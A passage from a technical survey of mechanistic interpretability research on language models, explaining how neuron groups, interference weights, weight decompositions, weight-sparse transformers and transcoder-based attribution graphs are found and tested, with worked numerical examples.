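Shilov and colleagues then counted how often each pair of neurons appeared among the top five on the same prompt. They converted each count into a z-score, which compares it with the count expected from the two neurons' individual frequencies, because a raw count would favour common neurons that often appear together by chance. Suppose two neurons each make the list on 100,000 of the ten million prompts. By chance they would appear together on about 1,000, with a standard deviation of roughly 32, so appearing together on 1,200 gives a z of about 6. Two rare neurons that each make the list on 1,000 prompts would be expected to appear together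 on 0.1, so appearing together on just five gives a z of about 15. Shilov and colleagues kept pairs that appeared together at least five times and had a z of at least 8, so only the rare pair in this example would stay in the graph.

The Leiden algorithm then divides the graph into groups. With the objective that Shilov and colleagues chose, it looks for a division that maximises the total of

sum of the edge weights inside a group − γ × number of pairs inside it

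where γ is the resolution. Take three neurons with z-scores of 100, 100 and 10 between them. At γ = 32, keeping all three together scores 210 − 96 = 114, and keeping only one of the strong pairs scores 100 − 32 = 68. At γ = 64 the scores are 18 and 36, so the algorithm splits the three. No single setting suits every behaviour, so the researchers ran the algorithm at six, from 32 to 1,024, and pooled the groups of up to 128 neurons. They excluded 17 neurons that made the list on more than a fifth of all prompts. These are the "always-on" neurons, which keep running during the sufficiency tests.

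Finally, they test each group on another ten million prompts, using the three tests from the first section. The group must be necessary, it must be sufficient within its layers, and those layers must matter. A group can pass on some of its layers and fail on the rest.

### How much the groups explain

Shilov and colleagues call a prompt explained if at least one group passes all three tests on it. The share of explained prompts depends on how many layers the group must cover:

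| Requirement | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| At least one layer | 10.3% |
| At least four layers | 8.7% |
| At least twelve layers | 3.3% |
| At least one layer, with no more than 16 neurons in the group | 6.7% |

Even when a prompt counts as explained, the explanation is partial, because attention and all the other layers run normally during the tests. The number of layers can also overstate how many matter for the prompt, because the tests evaluate a set of layers as a whole and the set can include some that hardly matter.

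As a baseline, the researchers randomly swapped neurons between groups within each layer. The shuffled groups explained about 3% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real groups in the same smaller experiment, which used one million prompts to find the groups. Shuffled groups can still explain some prompts because, when a group has to pass in only one layer, a single important neuron can be enough, whichever neurons it is grouped with. The 8.7% for four or more layers is therefore better evidence that neurons work in groups, although the baseline for that stricter requirement is unknown.

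The same experiment compared ways of scoring neurons, and ranking them by activation alone produced groups that explained 2.5% to 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled groups. A neuron's activity during a behaviour is evidently a poor guide to whether the behaviour depends on it.

Most of the groups have narrow functions. A language model sorted over 5,000 of them by function and put 42.3% in a class for completing common phrases such as "each other". Another 19.5% suppress a particular word. For example, one pair of neurons in layer 29 suppresses "fraction" and its variants. Without the pair, the probability of "fractions" after "we could conceivably give" rises from 0.21 to 0.74. Grammar groups make up only 2.9% of the sorted groups but account for 15.3% of the prompts that the sorted groups explain. Shilov and colleagues warn that some labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

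The remaining 90% of prompts may involve computations that many neurons share, or groups that the search missed. The search scores and changes neurons only at the last token. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the numbers at earlier positions, and the search can't connect them with the neurons that produce the answer. Each resolution also assigns every neuron to just one group, so a neuron that takes part in two behaviours is either left out of one behaviour's group, or the two behaviours merge into a single group. Pooling the six resolutions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

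### Six neurons and 64 subsets

The group that promotes vowel-initial words after "an" has only six neurons, in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, so every subset can be tested. The single removals described in the first section were part of an experiment in which Shilov and colleagues tried all 64 subsets on the same 100 prompts, again with the other neurons in those layers ablated. The table gives the mean KL divergence from the intact model for some of these subsets. L14:11888 means neuron 11888 in layer 14.

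| Neurons kept | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.65 |
| All except these two and L12:14182 | 2.20 |
| L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.07 |
| L5:3846 and L12:14182 | about 0.2 |
| L14:11888 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The strongest neuron, L14:11888, lowers the divergence by 3.88 when added to an empty group, but removing it from the full group raises the divergence by at most 0.01. Its Shapley value would average these two numbers with its contributions to groups of every size in between.

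Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. The neurons contribute unequally to the same result, and several combinations of them are enough to produce it. Removing L14:11888 and L5:3846 together from the full group raises the divergence by 0.59, while removing either one alone raises it by at most 0.01. The interaction is therefore between 0.57 and 0.59, positive as in the maximum network.

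That number does not prove that one neuron takes over when the other is missing. KL divergence isn't additive, so the choice of scale matters, as it did for probabilities in the first section. Suppose the model chooses between vowel-initial words and all others, and two neurons each add 4 to the logit of the first option, with the logits otherwise equal. Removing one neuron gives a KL divergence of only 0.016, and removing both gives 0.69. The interaction is zero in logits, but in KL divergence it is 0.69 − 0.016 − 0.016 = 0.66, a little more than in the real group.

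The six neurons might therefore affect the logits independently, with a combined effect larger than the behaviour requires. Recording the logits of vowel-initial and other words for the same 64 subsets would test this, and would take only 6,400 runs. If the effects do add up, an engineer who wants to weaken the behaviour can calculate the effect of turning down any combination of neurons from their separate effects on the logits.

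The six neurons also seem to interact with neurons outside the group. On a larger sample of prompts ending in "an", removing the six alone gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing them along with nearly all the other MLP neurons in their layers gave 3.15. Without the six, the other neurons in those layers apparently push the prediction further from the original. Shilov and colleagues don't say which neurons are responsible.

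By contrast, a group of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 copies names from earlier in the text, such as the "Delta" in a file called Delta.exe. Removing L23:6134 from this group raises the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The copying may depend on this neuron in combination with the others, as in the product network, or the neuron may produce most of the copying by itself. Either way, an engineer could disable the copying by silencing L23:6134.

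### Who influences whom within a group

The links in the graph have no direction. Two neurons may appear on the same prompts because one activates the other, or because both respond to the same word. Shilov and colleagues expect both arrangements, with some groups computing a result in successive steps and others writing the same direction to the residual stream several times.

The direct method from the previous section would show whether the six neurons in the vowel group act separately or through one another. Each is in a different layer, so an experimenter could remove the first five in turn and record the activations of the later ones. On 100 prompts this takes 500 runs. If the later activations hardly change, the six neurons are separate detectors of "an". If they fall, the early neurons also act through the later ones, and turning down an early neuron would reduce several neurons'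 contributions to "an" at once.

### Neurons that add

The internal organisation of one group is much clearer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that add numbers. The model uses them for "18+4=" and for questions such as which month is six months after August. For the month question, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February in later layers.

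To find the neurons, the researchers trained a small set of directions in the residual stream so that patching only those directions from another prompt gave the model the other prompt's answer. They then selected the neurons that write mostly into this part of the stream:

overlap = length of the write vector's projection onto these directions / length of the write vector

with a threshold of 0.4. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent. For the calendar and clock questions it covers steps of up to one full cycle.

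| | Intact model | 28 neurons set to zero | Other neurons in layer 18 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 | 3.0 |
| Months | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 | 14.6 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 | 20.4 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 | 16.3 |

The neurons divide into clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A cluster with period 5 represents the remainder when the sum is divided by 5, which is the same for 17, 22 and 27. The remainder corresponds to an angle, with 72° for each unit. Each neuron in the cluster outputs a vector in a fixed direction, scaled by its activation, and these vectors add up to one that points at roughly the angle for that remainder.

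Suppose for simplicity that a cluster has only two neurons, one writing at 90° and the other at 180°. A sum of 22 leaves a remainder of 2, so the combined arrow should point at 144°, which it does when the activations are 0.59 and 0.81. Without the second neuron, the arrow points at 90°, which is closer to 72° (a remainder of 1) than to 144°, so removing that neuron changes the answer the cluster represents. The neurons' contributions to the stream simply add, but neither neuron represents the remainder alone.

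The clusters also depend on each other. Neurons with period 2 indicate only whether the sum is odd or even, and neurons with longer periods locate it more roughly. When Feucht and colleagues removed just the two neurons with period 2, some of the probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring numbers, as if the model still represented the approximate sum but no longer whether it was odd or even.

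Many of the neurons combine the two numbers by multiplication. Llama's neurons are gated, and for questions about hours, 17 of the 28 take one number mainly through the gate reading and the other mainly through the linear reading. In one neuron, the gate reading responds to starting hours that are multiples of five, such as 15:00, and the linear reading responds to steps that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by five, such as six hours. The neuron is strongly active only if both conditions hold, much like the product network.

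These results come from a single model, and the list of neurons is probably incomplete. With only the 28 neurons left in the layer, most of the errors were on large numbers, which suggests that some neurons with long periods are missing. Shilov and colleagues also used the 28 neurons to check their scores. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18 included 17 of the 28 on addition prompts, and 14 of the 15 that Feucht and colleagues had identified for weekdays.

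### Neurons that several tasks share

An engineer who silences a group of neurons to fix one task also needs to know which other tasks rely on those neurons. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) compared 46 tasks in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they used attribution patching to select the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effects.

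The neurons selected for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. The researchers then replaced the values of the neurons selected for one task with their values from an altered prompt and measured the model's accuracy on another task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% if the tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5% if they were not. Setting the neurons to zero or to their average values gave similar results.

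The damage within a domain is large for such a modest overlap. The few shared neurons may be the most important, or the neurons selected for one task may supply information to those selected for the other. Han and colleagues chose neurons by their individual scores and removed each set as a whole, so the data don't distinguish between these explanations. Removing only the shared neurons, and then only the others, would help tell them apart.

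For repairs, the averages hide large differences between domains:

| Neurons selected for a task in | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Silencing a set of neurons to stop a fault in arithmetic would probably leave grammar alone, but it could easily damage logic or code.

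## Reading connections from the weights, and training models with fewer of them

Han and colleagues had to run their models to find out which tasks share neurons, but we can compute the direct connections between neurons from the weights alone. Each connection is the dot product of a neuron's write vector with a later neuron's read weights, so it is the same for every prompt.

Llama-3.1-8B has about 102 billion pairs of neurons in different layers. The later neuron in each pair has two sets of read weights, so covering every pair takes about 204 billion dot products. A modern graphics processor can compute them all in well under a minute, whereas patching the same pairs would take years.

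The resulting table doesn't show when each neuron is active, although the weights give some indication of how often. In GPT-2 models, Gurnee and colleagues found that the cosine between a neuron's read weights and its own write vector was closely related to how often the neuron is active. Almost all very frequently active neurons write in nearly the opposite direction to the one they read. But two neurons that are each active on 1% of tokens may be active on exactly the same tokens or never on the same one, and their connection matters only if they are sometimes active together.

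### Large connections that never matter

Superposition produces connections that serve no purpose in the model. In the earlier example that put three concepts into two numbers, anything that writes concept A lowers the reading of concept B by half as much. If A and B never occur together, this does no harm, so there is no training pressure to remove it. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study such connections, which they call interference weights, in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They consider these weights a central obstacle to understanding a model as a whole, and say that avoiding them was their main reason for tracing influence one prompt at a time.

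In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found clear examples of interference weights in a trained transformer. Their model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. They replaced its MLP neurons with learned features, because neurons often have several meanings, and computed all the connections between tokens, positions, features and logits. This gave about 331 million connections, more than a hundred times the number of parameters.

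After "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model has to predict "E". The strongest direct connection from the last token, "IN", is to "utions", but other paths through the model outweigh it. "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so this connection makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output.

To separate such connections from useful ones, Turner and colleagues estimate how far each connection moves the output distribution:

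effectiveness = ½ × average over the text of Var(a)

where a lists what the connection adds to each logit, and the variance weights every token by its output probability. For a connection to a single logit, the variance is a² × p × (1 − p), where p is that token's probability. A connection that adds 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.3 scores ½ × 0.21 = 0.105. One that adds 3 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores about 0.00045, so it is three times as strong but over two hundred times less effective.

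Sorted this way, "utions" drops to around a thousandth of the effectiveness of the best connections from "IN", and "E" rises to second place, behind "T". Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the model's loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Raw strength was a much worse guide to which connections could be removed, though it isn't always misleading. For example, the strongest connections of a feature for Chinese text favour the first bytes of Chinese characters.

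Another feature, which is active at line breaks in code, shows a different way to misread the table. Its strongest positive direct connections come from positions in the text. Position also affects it through attention, with almost exactly the opposite effect, so the two add up to a nearly constant value. Someone who read only the direct connections would wrongly conclude that the feature depends on position.

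Many connections remain even after the useless ones are removed. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total benefit would require 2.4% of the connections, or about 8 million, which is more than twice the number of parameters in the model. Keeping 99% would require 13.6%. They suspect that using units other than tokens and features would give a shorter list.

Their units are not neurons, but neurons should have the same problem because they also far outnumber the dimensions of the stream they share. The studies that used weight alignment to predict which later components respond to a change avoided part of this problem by first choosing components that have an effect on the task.

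### Splitting a neuron's weights

A neuron with several meanings has only one write vector, so its connection to a later neuron mixes connections that matter on different texts. Avrahamy and colleagues used a method called ROTATE to split neurons' weights into components without running the model on any text.

It relies on kurtosis, which measures how far a set of numbers is dominated by a few extreme values:

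kurtosis = average of ((z − mean) / standard deviation)⁴

Here z is the list of logits (token scores) that the model would produce if it converted a vector directly into logits. The kurtosis is 98 if the vector raises one logit in a hundred by a fixed amount and leaves the rest unchanged, and 1 if it raises half the logits and lowers the other half by the same amount. In Llama-2-7B, neurons that earlier researchers had linked to a single concept had a median kurtosis higher than that of 90% of random neurons from the same layers.

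Starting from a neuron's weight vector w, ROTATE looks for a vector v of the same length that minimises

−λ × log(1 + kurtosis of v's logits) + 1 − cosine(w, v)

The first term favours vectors that affect a few tokens strongly, and the second keeps v close to the original weights. The program then hides the tokens that stand out in v and searches again.

To test the components, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each one and write some texts that matched the description and some that didn't. They counted a component as faithful if the neuron was clearly more active on the matching texts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 71% of components passed in layer 18 and 58% in layer 22, compared with 46% to 47% in Gemma-2-2B-it. On the same test, directions from sparse autoencoders scored 33% to 49%, and a random baseline scored 17% to 25%.

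They also removed single components from write vectors and had the model express the remaining vector in words. The removed component's tokens then appeared 87% to 90% less often. Removing a different component of the same neuron made them 14% to 24% more common on average, though results varied widely. An engineer might therefore be able to remove one function of a neuron and keep the others. However, the experiment shows only how the model decodes the vector when prompted to, not how the removal affects later neurons or the model's ordinary output. The researchers leave interactions between components to future work.

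### Splitting whole weight matrices

Other methods ignore the boundaries between neurons and split a whole weight matrix into simple parts. Each part reads one direction v and writes another direction u. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) gives the contribution of one part, for an input x, as

contribution = importance × (v · x) × u

where the importance depends on the text and is zero when the part plays no role. If x = (3, 1), v = (1, 0), u = (0, 2) and the importance is 1, the part adds (0, 6) to the matrix's output.

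In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Two earlier versions of the approach had worked on toy models, and other researchers had tried the second on a single layer of GPT-2 small. The new version, called VPD, split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were in use. On average, 205 of them were important at each position in the text.

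A second network learns to predict the importance of each part, as a number between 0 and 1. During training, the program multiplies each part by a factor between its importance and 1, so a part with an importance of 1 stays unchanged and one with an importance of 0 can be reduced by any amount. The model's output should stay the same whatever the factors are, and a penalty keeps the importance values low. The program draws some factors at random and chooses others by gradient ascent to change the output as much as possible.

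This is a stricter test than removing all the unimportant parts at once. Suppose one part adds 2 to the output and another subtracts 2. Removing both changes nothing, so the weaker test would let the program discard both. The stricter test counts both as important, because removing either one alone changes the output. It can still miss backups, however. Suppose the parts are a and b in the maximum network, and each can produce the whole output by itself. Marking only a as important is enough, because the output then stays at 1 whatever happens to b. The penalty is lower for a shorter list, so the method can leave b out.

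The split model had a loss of 2.72 with all its parts, compared with 2.71 for the original. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the important parts, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on how they applied the importance values. The original model had reached those losses about a tenth of the way through its training, so the short lists of important parts leave out a good deal.

A search could also find damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant parts. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25.3 after 160. So parts that are each safe to remove may not be safe to remove together, although an engineer is unlikely to choose the worst combination by accident. Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete resistance to such attacks would not necessarily be desirable. They also edited by hand the parts involved in predicting emotions and changed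 the model's behaviour as intended, which they present as a proof of concept.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, put the limit on connections instead. They approximate a weight matrix W by the product of two matrices A and B that consist mostly of zeros:

minimise the average of ‖hW − hAB‖², with at most K nonzero entries in A and B together

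where h is an activation vector from real text. Each coordinate between A and B acts as a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. A part that reads all 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's stream and writes to all 3,072 neurons of a layer has 3,840 connections. A unit that reads three and writes to two has five.

Yan and colleagues' method matched the accuracy of the alternatives with less than 1% of the data. It also needed fewer connections to reach the same levels of sufficiency and necessity on tasks in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B, which is much larger than most models in this field. The original VPD wasn't accurate enough for this comparison, so they used a modified version. Most of their experiments replace one matrix and leave the rest of the model dense. They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, but had to fine-tune the remaining entries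 first because the small errors in each matrix add up.

### Training with almost all weights at zero

All these methods try to find simple connections in a model that could use every weight during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained models to have few connections.

After every training step, the program keeps the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. With a limit of two, for example, a matrix with the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7 would become 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. A weight set to zero still receives updates and can return if an update makes it large enough. The limit starts high enough to allow all weights and falls gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is left. A milder rule keeps about a quarter of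 the activations at each point.

In a model trained to have few connections, each neuron reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which the researchers call channels. Spreading one concept over many channels would use up scarce connections, so training discourages it.

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and another requires tracking whether a variable holds a set or a string.

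To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node a trainable number. Nodes are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a block reads or writes a channel of the stream. If a node's number is positive, the node works normally, and otherwise the program fixes it at its average over the training text. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together to minimise

task loss + penalty × number of nodes kept

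A switch that is either on or off has no useful gradient, so the program uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The search stops at a task loss of 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the right token. Like the trained scores of *Matryoshka Attribution*, the search can detect some combinations that removing components one at a time misses. It found much smaller circuits than a ranking by gradient attribution did.

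At the same task loss, circuits in a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller than in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit's few nodes from the complete model severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. But fixing nodes at their average is a fairly lenient test. Gao and colleagues say that the circuits do much worse under a stricter test, in which the nodes outside them take values from random other texts.

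### The circuit that closes strings

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and an edge here is a single nonzero weight. It works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there to the current position. A positive value favours a closing double mark and a negative value favours a single one.

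The circuit also shows how the two neurons interact. In an invented example with a text of ten tokens, the first neuron raises the attention score of the opening mark from 0 to 5, while the other nine tokens stay at 0. The mark then receives 94% of the head's attention. If the second neuron's signal at the mark is +1, the head writes 0.94.

| | Head's output |
|---|---|
| Both neurons intact | 0.94 |
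| Without the neuron that finds the mark | 0.10 |
| Without the neuron that gives its type | 0 |
| Without both | 0 |

The interaction is 0.94 − 0.84 − 0.94 = −0.84, as in the product network. The wiring here is enough to predict this interaction, because one neuron controls where the head attends and the other controls what it copies. In a dense model, an experimenter would have to remove the neurons together to discover it.

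The two neurons and the two attention channels that read them have 41 direct connections, and this task uses 9 of them. An engineer who plans to change one of these components can therefore list and check its other direct connections, of which there are at most 32. A neuron in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B has hundreds of thousands of direct connections.

The list is incomplete. An edge may lead to a channel that many later components read, so the engineer has to follow it further. The models also normalise the stream, which links components that share no edge. Some nodes in the circuit have a second meaning elsewhere in the training text, so a change that looks safe for strings could affect other code.

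### Predicting a failure from a circuit

A second circuit determines whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. An attention channel in layer 2 is active on every opening bracket, and its head averages this signal over all tokens so far. A head in layer 4 compares the average with a threshold, and the model closes two brackets if the average exceeds it.

Averaging is an odd way to count open brackets, because the result also depends on the length of the text. In a 10-token text, two open brackets give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates nested lists from flat ones. In a 40-token text, two open brackets give an average of only 0.05, so the circuit should mistake the nested list for a flat one.

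Gao and colleagues tested this on the complete model, and it did fail on long nested lists. The failures followed the strength of the averaged signal. In a second test, they put extra opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, and the model closed two brackets instead of one. These new failures are better evidence for the circuit than reproducing the behaviour that researchers used to find it. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may use the same kind of average, but the shared weakness doesn't prove it.

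The circuit is more complicated than this description. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and 59 components that the researchers left out of their account add another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task. A head in layer 3 also repeats and amplifies the signal from layer 2. After checking that the two signals were nearly proportional, the researchers removed this head and strengthened layer 2 to compensate. Even a model with very few weights can contain redundancy, and silencing only the layer 2 head could leave part of the count in place.

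Turner and colleagues also note that Drori, who trained models in the same way, found that small, readable circuits can misrepresent what the model computes.

### Whether single weights can be understood

These circuits come from tasks that the researchers chose, and a weight that makes sense in one task may do something else in another. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single MLP weights on ordinary text. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed up to 100 short rules for where the weight matters, such as "after an opening quotation mark".

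To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applies:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight kept only where the rule applies − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

Suppose the loss is 3.000 normally, 3.010 without the weight and 3.002 with the weight kept only where the rule applies. The recovery is then 1 − 0.002/0.010 = 0.8. They also calculated the recovery for the opposite rule, which should be low. A weight passed if its rule recovered at least 75%, the opposite rule recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

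The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed. The last column includes only those that passed reliably on ten more samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

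The first model comes from Gao and colleagues. The next two come from Drori and share an architecture, so the difference between them is the best evidence that sparsity itself helps. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect on the loss passed reliably.

Still, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in every model have no reliable rule of this kind. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what the weight does. Such a rule would still be useful for repairs, because an engineer could use it to choose which texts to check for side effects after changing the weight.

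### What sparse training costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that graphics processors are fastest when they multiply full blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros don't let them skip any blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits for dense blocks are about 16 times as fast as those that can handle scattered weights. Many neurons also stop working during training.

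Making sparse models larger, by adding possible connections while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, improved their predictions and made their circuits smaller. But the researchers have not managed to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones.

They therefore tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse one alongside it. They added a pair of simple translators, called bridges, before each attention and MLP block. One bridge converts the dense model's activations into activations for the sparse model, and the other does the reverse. The training objective favors accurate predictions when a computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

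In one experiment with a sparse and a dense model, each with four layers, the prompt contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark. The researchers took the channel in the sparse model that encodes the type of mark, calculated how it would change if the mark were single, and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

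Both experiments show that a direction from the sparse model can steer the dense one, but not that the dense model's neurons affect one another as the sparse model's edges suggest. To test that, an experimenter could translate a change in an early sparse node into the dense model, run the dense model, and check whether its later activations change as the sparse circuit predicts. Gao and colleagues propose training bridged sparse models on narrow sets of prompts, such as those involving deception or refusal, because explaining less of the dense model would take less computation.

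## Replacing neurons with learned features

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model to help explain a dense one. A more common approach is to train a small sparse network on the dense model's activations and study that network's units, called learned features, instead of the neurons. The argument for this is that if each concept is spread over several neurons, the influence of one neuron on another is the wrong thing to map.

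Suppose two neurons represent concept A with activations of 0.6 and 0.8, and concept B with activations of 0.8 and −0.6. A later neuron, c, takes both as inputs, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8. Concept A raises c by 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Concept B adds 0.48 through the first neuron and subtracts 0.48 through the second, so it has no effect on c. On a text about B, a map of neurons therefore shows two sizeable influences on c where a map of concepts shows none.

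### From autoencoders to transcoders

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x from one place in the model and rebuilds it from a few features. In one common form,

feature activations f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

reconstruction x̂ = W_dec f + b

Each row of the encoder matrix W_enc is the direction that one feature reads, and each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction that it writes. The vectors b and b_enc are constants learned in training. There are usually many more features than numbers in x. Training minimises a loss such as the one in *CASL* (2026), a study of diffusion models:

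‖x̂ − x‖² + λ × sum of the feature activations

The first term makes the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps most features at zero.

In the earlier example of three concepts stored in two numbers, suppose each concept has one feature that reads and writes its direction, and the constants are zero. A concept that occurs alone is reconstructed perfectly. If A and B occur together, their features each read only 0.5, so the reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43) instead of (0.5, 0.87), and the missing half is the reconstruction error.

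An autoencoder describes only one place in the network. To find out how one of its features affects a later feature, a researcher has to follow the effect through the MLP blocks in between. This is difficult because, as Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, point out, such a feature typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder gets around the problem by imitating the MLP block itself. It receives the block's input x and learns to predict the block's output:

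feature activations z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

predicted MLP output = W_dec z + b_dec

The direct connection between two transcoder features is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector, just as the direct connection between two neurons is the dot product of the earlier neuron's write vector and the later neuron's read weights.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, went a step further at Anthropic with the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

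predicted MLP output at layer ℓ = sum over layers k ≤ ℓ of (decoder from k to ℓ) × (feature activations at k)

They trained the transcoders with a sparsity penalty that levels off as an activation grows, so it mostly limits how many features are active. They applied the method to an 18-layer research model, using up to 10 million features, and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using up to 30 million. The larger of the research model's transcoders averaged 88 active features per token and had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Haiku's averaged 235 active features per token and had an error of 21.7%.

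### How an attribution graph works

Replacing every MLP block with the transcoder produces a replacement model. The best one for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, since it used only prompts on which the original predicted the right token with less than 80% probability. Still, a replacement model that predicts a different token on half of these prompts is not a safe basis for explaining a particular answer.

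Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's errors on that prompt and freeze the attention shares and the normalisation scale at their original values. The replacement model's output then matches the original model's exactly, but only because of these corrections, and the two models may still respond differently to a change.

The attribution graph describes this local model. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt tokens, the candidate output tokens and the errors. An edge from feature s to feature t is the activation of s times its direct weight on t, much as in the neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues traced. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. If a feature receives +3 and −1 from two earlier features, +0.5 from a token and +0.5 from an error node, its input is 3. The error node has no incoming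 edges, so a researcher can't trace the 0.5 from the error node further back.

Everything between features is linear, so two features can interact only where a later feature crosses its threshold. The graph leaves out the original model's other interactions. For example, with attention frozen, a graph of the sparse circuit that closes strings would omit the neuron that directs the attention head.

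Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each edge, then rescale the edges into each node to sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its rescaled edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If feature s supplies 0.5 of t's input, t supplies 0.4 of the output's input, and s also supplies 0.1 of the output's input directly, the influence of s is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and lowers the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%. Because taking absolute values removes the signs, two strong paths that cancel each other would both survive.

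### Checking the graphs

For one prompt, the model must finish the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the right letters, and these combine to give "DAG". To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of a group of features. They recorded the activations of later groups as well as the output, which most of the neuron experiments did not do. Reversing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" features weakened the later features for "DA", as expected from the graph.

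They did the same for 36 + 59 in Haiku, where one path computes the last digit of the sum and others its approximate size. Suppressing the features for a final 6 in the first number changed the answer from 95 to 98, and suppressing those for the final 9 in the second changed it to 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but not the 91, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

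These checks were lenient because the researchers usually changed several features at once, chose the range of layers with the largest effect and kept attention frozen. In broader checks across pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature on the later one. When the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The two models diverged considerably more over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. An engineer could reasonably use a graph to decide what to test, but not to calculate the result of a repair.

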